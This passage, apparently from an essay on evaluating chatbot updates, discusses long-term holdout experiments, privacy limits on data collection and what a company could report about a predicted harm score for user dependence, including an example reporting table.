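Alternatively, the company could keep one group on the old version and give the other each new model as it comes out. This is cheaper and closer to what users experience. Sigerson and colleagues note that many long experiments on platforms take this form and measure the effect of the whole sequence of changes. If the index predicted little harm from any of five updates and the groups end up 4 points apart, the company knows something went wrong but not which update was responsible.

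Long experiments are feasible. Sigerson and colleagues count at least seven platforms that have tested a single feature for three months or more. The drawbacks include the engineering work and withholding a better product from some users.

The ethical objections are stronger when the outcome is a harm. If the company has good reason to think that an update is safe, a holdout only delays an improvement for a small group. But if the score predicts serious harm, giving people the update for a year to check the score would be hard to defend. The company can therefore usually audit only the updates it releases, so it will learn about harms that the index missed but very little about false alarms. It should also decide in advance what interim result would end an audit early. In the heart-drug trial, the investigators stopped early when deaths rose.

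Following people for a year also means collecting sensitive information about them. Li and colleagues warn that a safety measure can create a new risk if it leads a company to collect more personal data than it needs. They recommend getting consent, collecting only the data needed, securing access to it and limiting how long the company keeps it. A questionnaire every few months meets these conditions more easily than software that reads every conversation for signs of loneliness.

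Li and colleagues think the main objection to long studies is that they are expensive and could delay systems that help people. They reply that developers can match the amount of evidence to the role they claim for a system. A tool that reformats spreadsheets needs no year-long study of dependence, but a chatbot sold as a companion or personal adviser needs evidence about sustained use. Li and colleagues suggest that developers test easily reversible safeguards while better evidence accumulates, and they don't ask for proof of safety before release.

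The reply is sensible, but people can use a product for more than its developer claims, as when they began asking ChatGPT, a general assistant, for deeply personal advice. So the evidence should depend on actual use as well as the advertised role. Auditing after release avoids the delay, but users bear any harm in the meantime. When the top of the range for an update exceeds what the company would tolerate, it would be better to release it to a limited group first.

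### What to report

Reporting only that an update "scored 1.8" would be almost useless to a regulator. The table shows what the invented company could publish instead.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Target harm | Change in the average problematic-use score (0 to 100) after twelve months with the update, compared with twelve months on the old version, among adult users |
| Evaluation window | Four weeks, with surrogates measured in week four |
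| Predicted harm | 1.8 points; 95% interval 1.3 to 2.3 if the assumptions hold |
| Source and date of weights | Regression on users of the old version, surveyed in early 2025 and again a year later |
| Kinds of change covered | Changes of tone; not memory or voice |
| Sensitivity limit | Positive if the average gap between mappings is below 1.3 points; with the company's limit of 2, the range is −0.7 to 4.3 |
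| Next check | Twelve-month survey of the holdout group, with a date and a commitment to publish |

The entry on kinds of change is the most damaging, because the update gives the chatbot a longer memory as well as a warmer tone, and nobody in the old records used the longer memory. A reader would see at once that the score may leave out much of the harm. The company should list the kinds of change covered before it calculates the score, so that it can't redraw the categories to include an update it wants to release.

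The target has to describe the people and the product precisely. Li and colleagues ask developers to report which population and configuration they studied and which contexts they did not test. The same model can affect people differently if its instructions change or memory is on by default. Sigerson and colleagues add that short experiments tend to include too many very active users, because they miss people who don't open the product during the test. A prediction for heavy users may not apply to people who use the product once a month.

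Staff may have good reason to adjust a score, for example when interviews with users suggest that the effect will grow. The workshop participants thought such adjustments were appropriate. The company should publish the original score next to the adjusted one and give the reason for the change, because otherwise a later audit couldn't show whether the index or the adjustment was wrong.

The date of the next check is also the expiry date for the weights. If the company cancels the survey, or the survey shows an error larger than the stated limit, the company should stop using those weights for new releases until it has re-estimated them. It should also recalculate the scores of earlier updates that relied on them, since some of those updates may still be in use.
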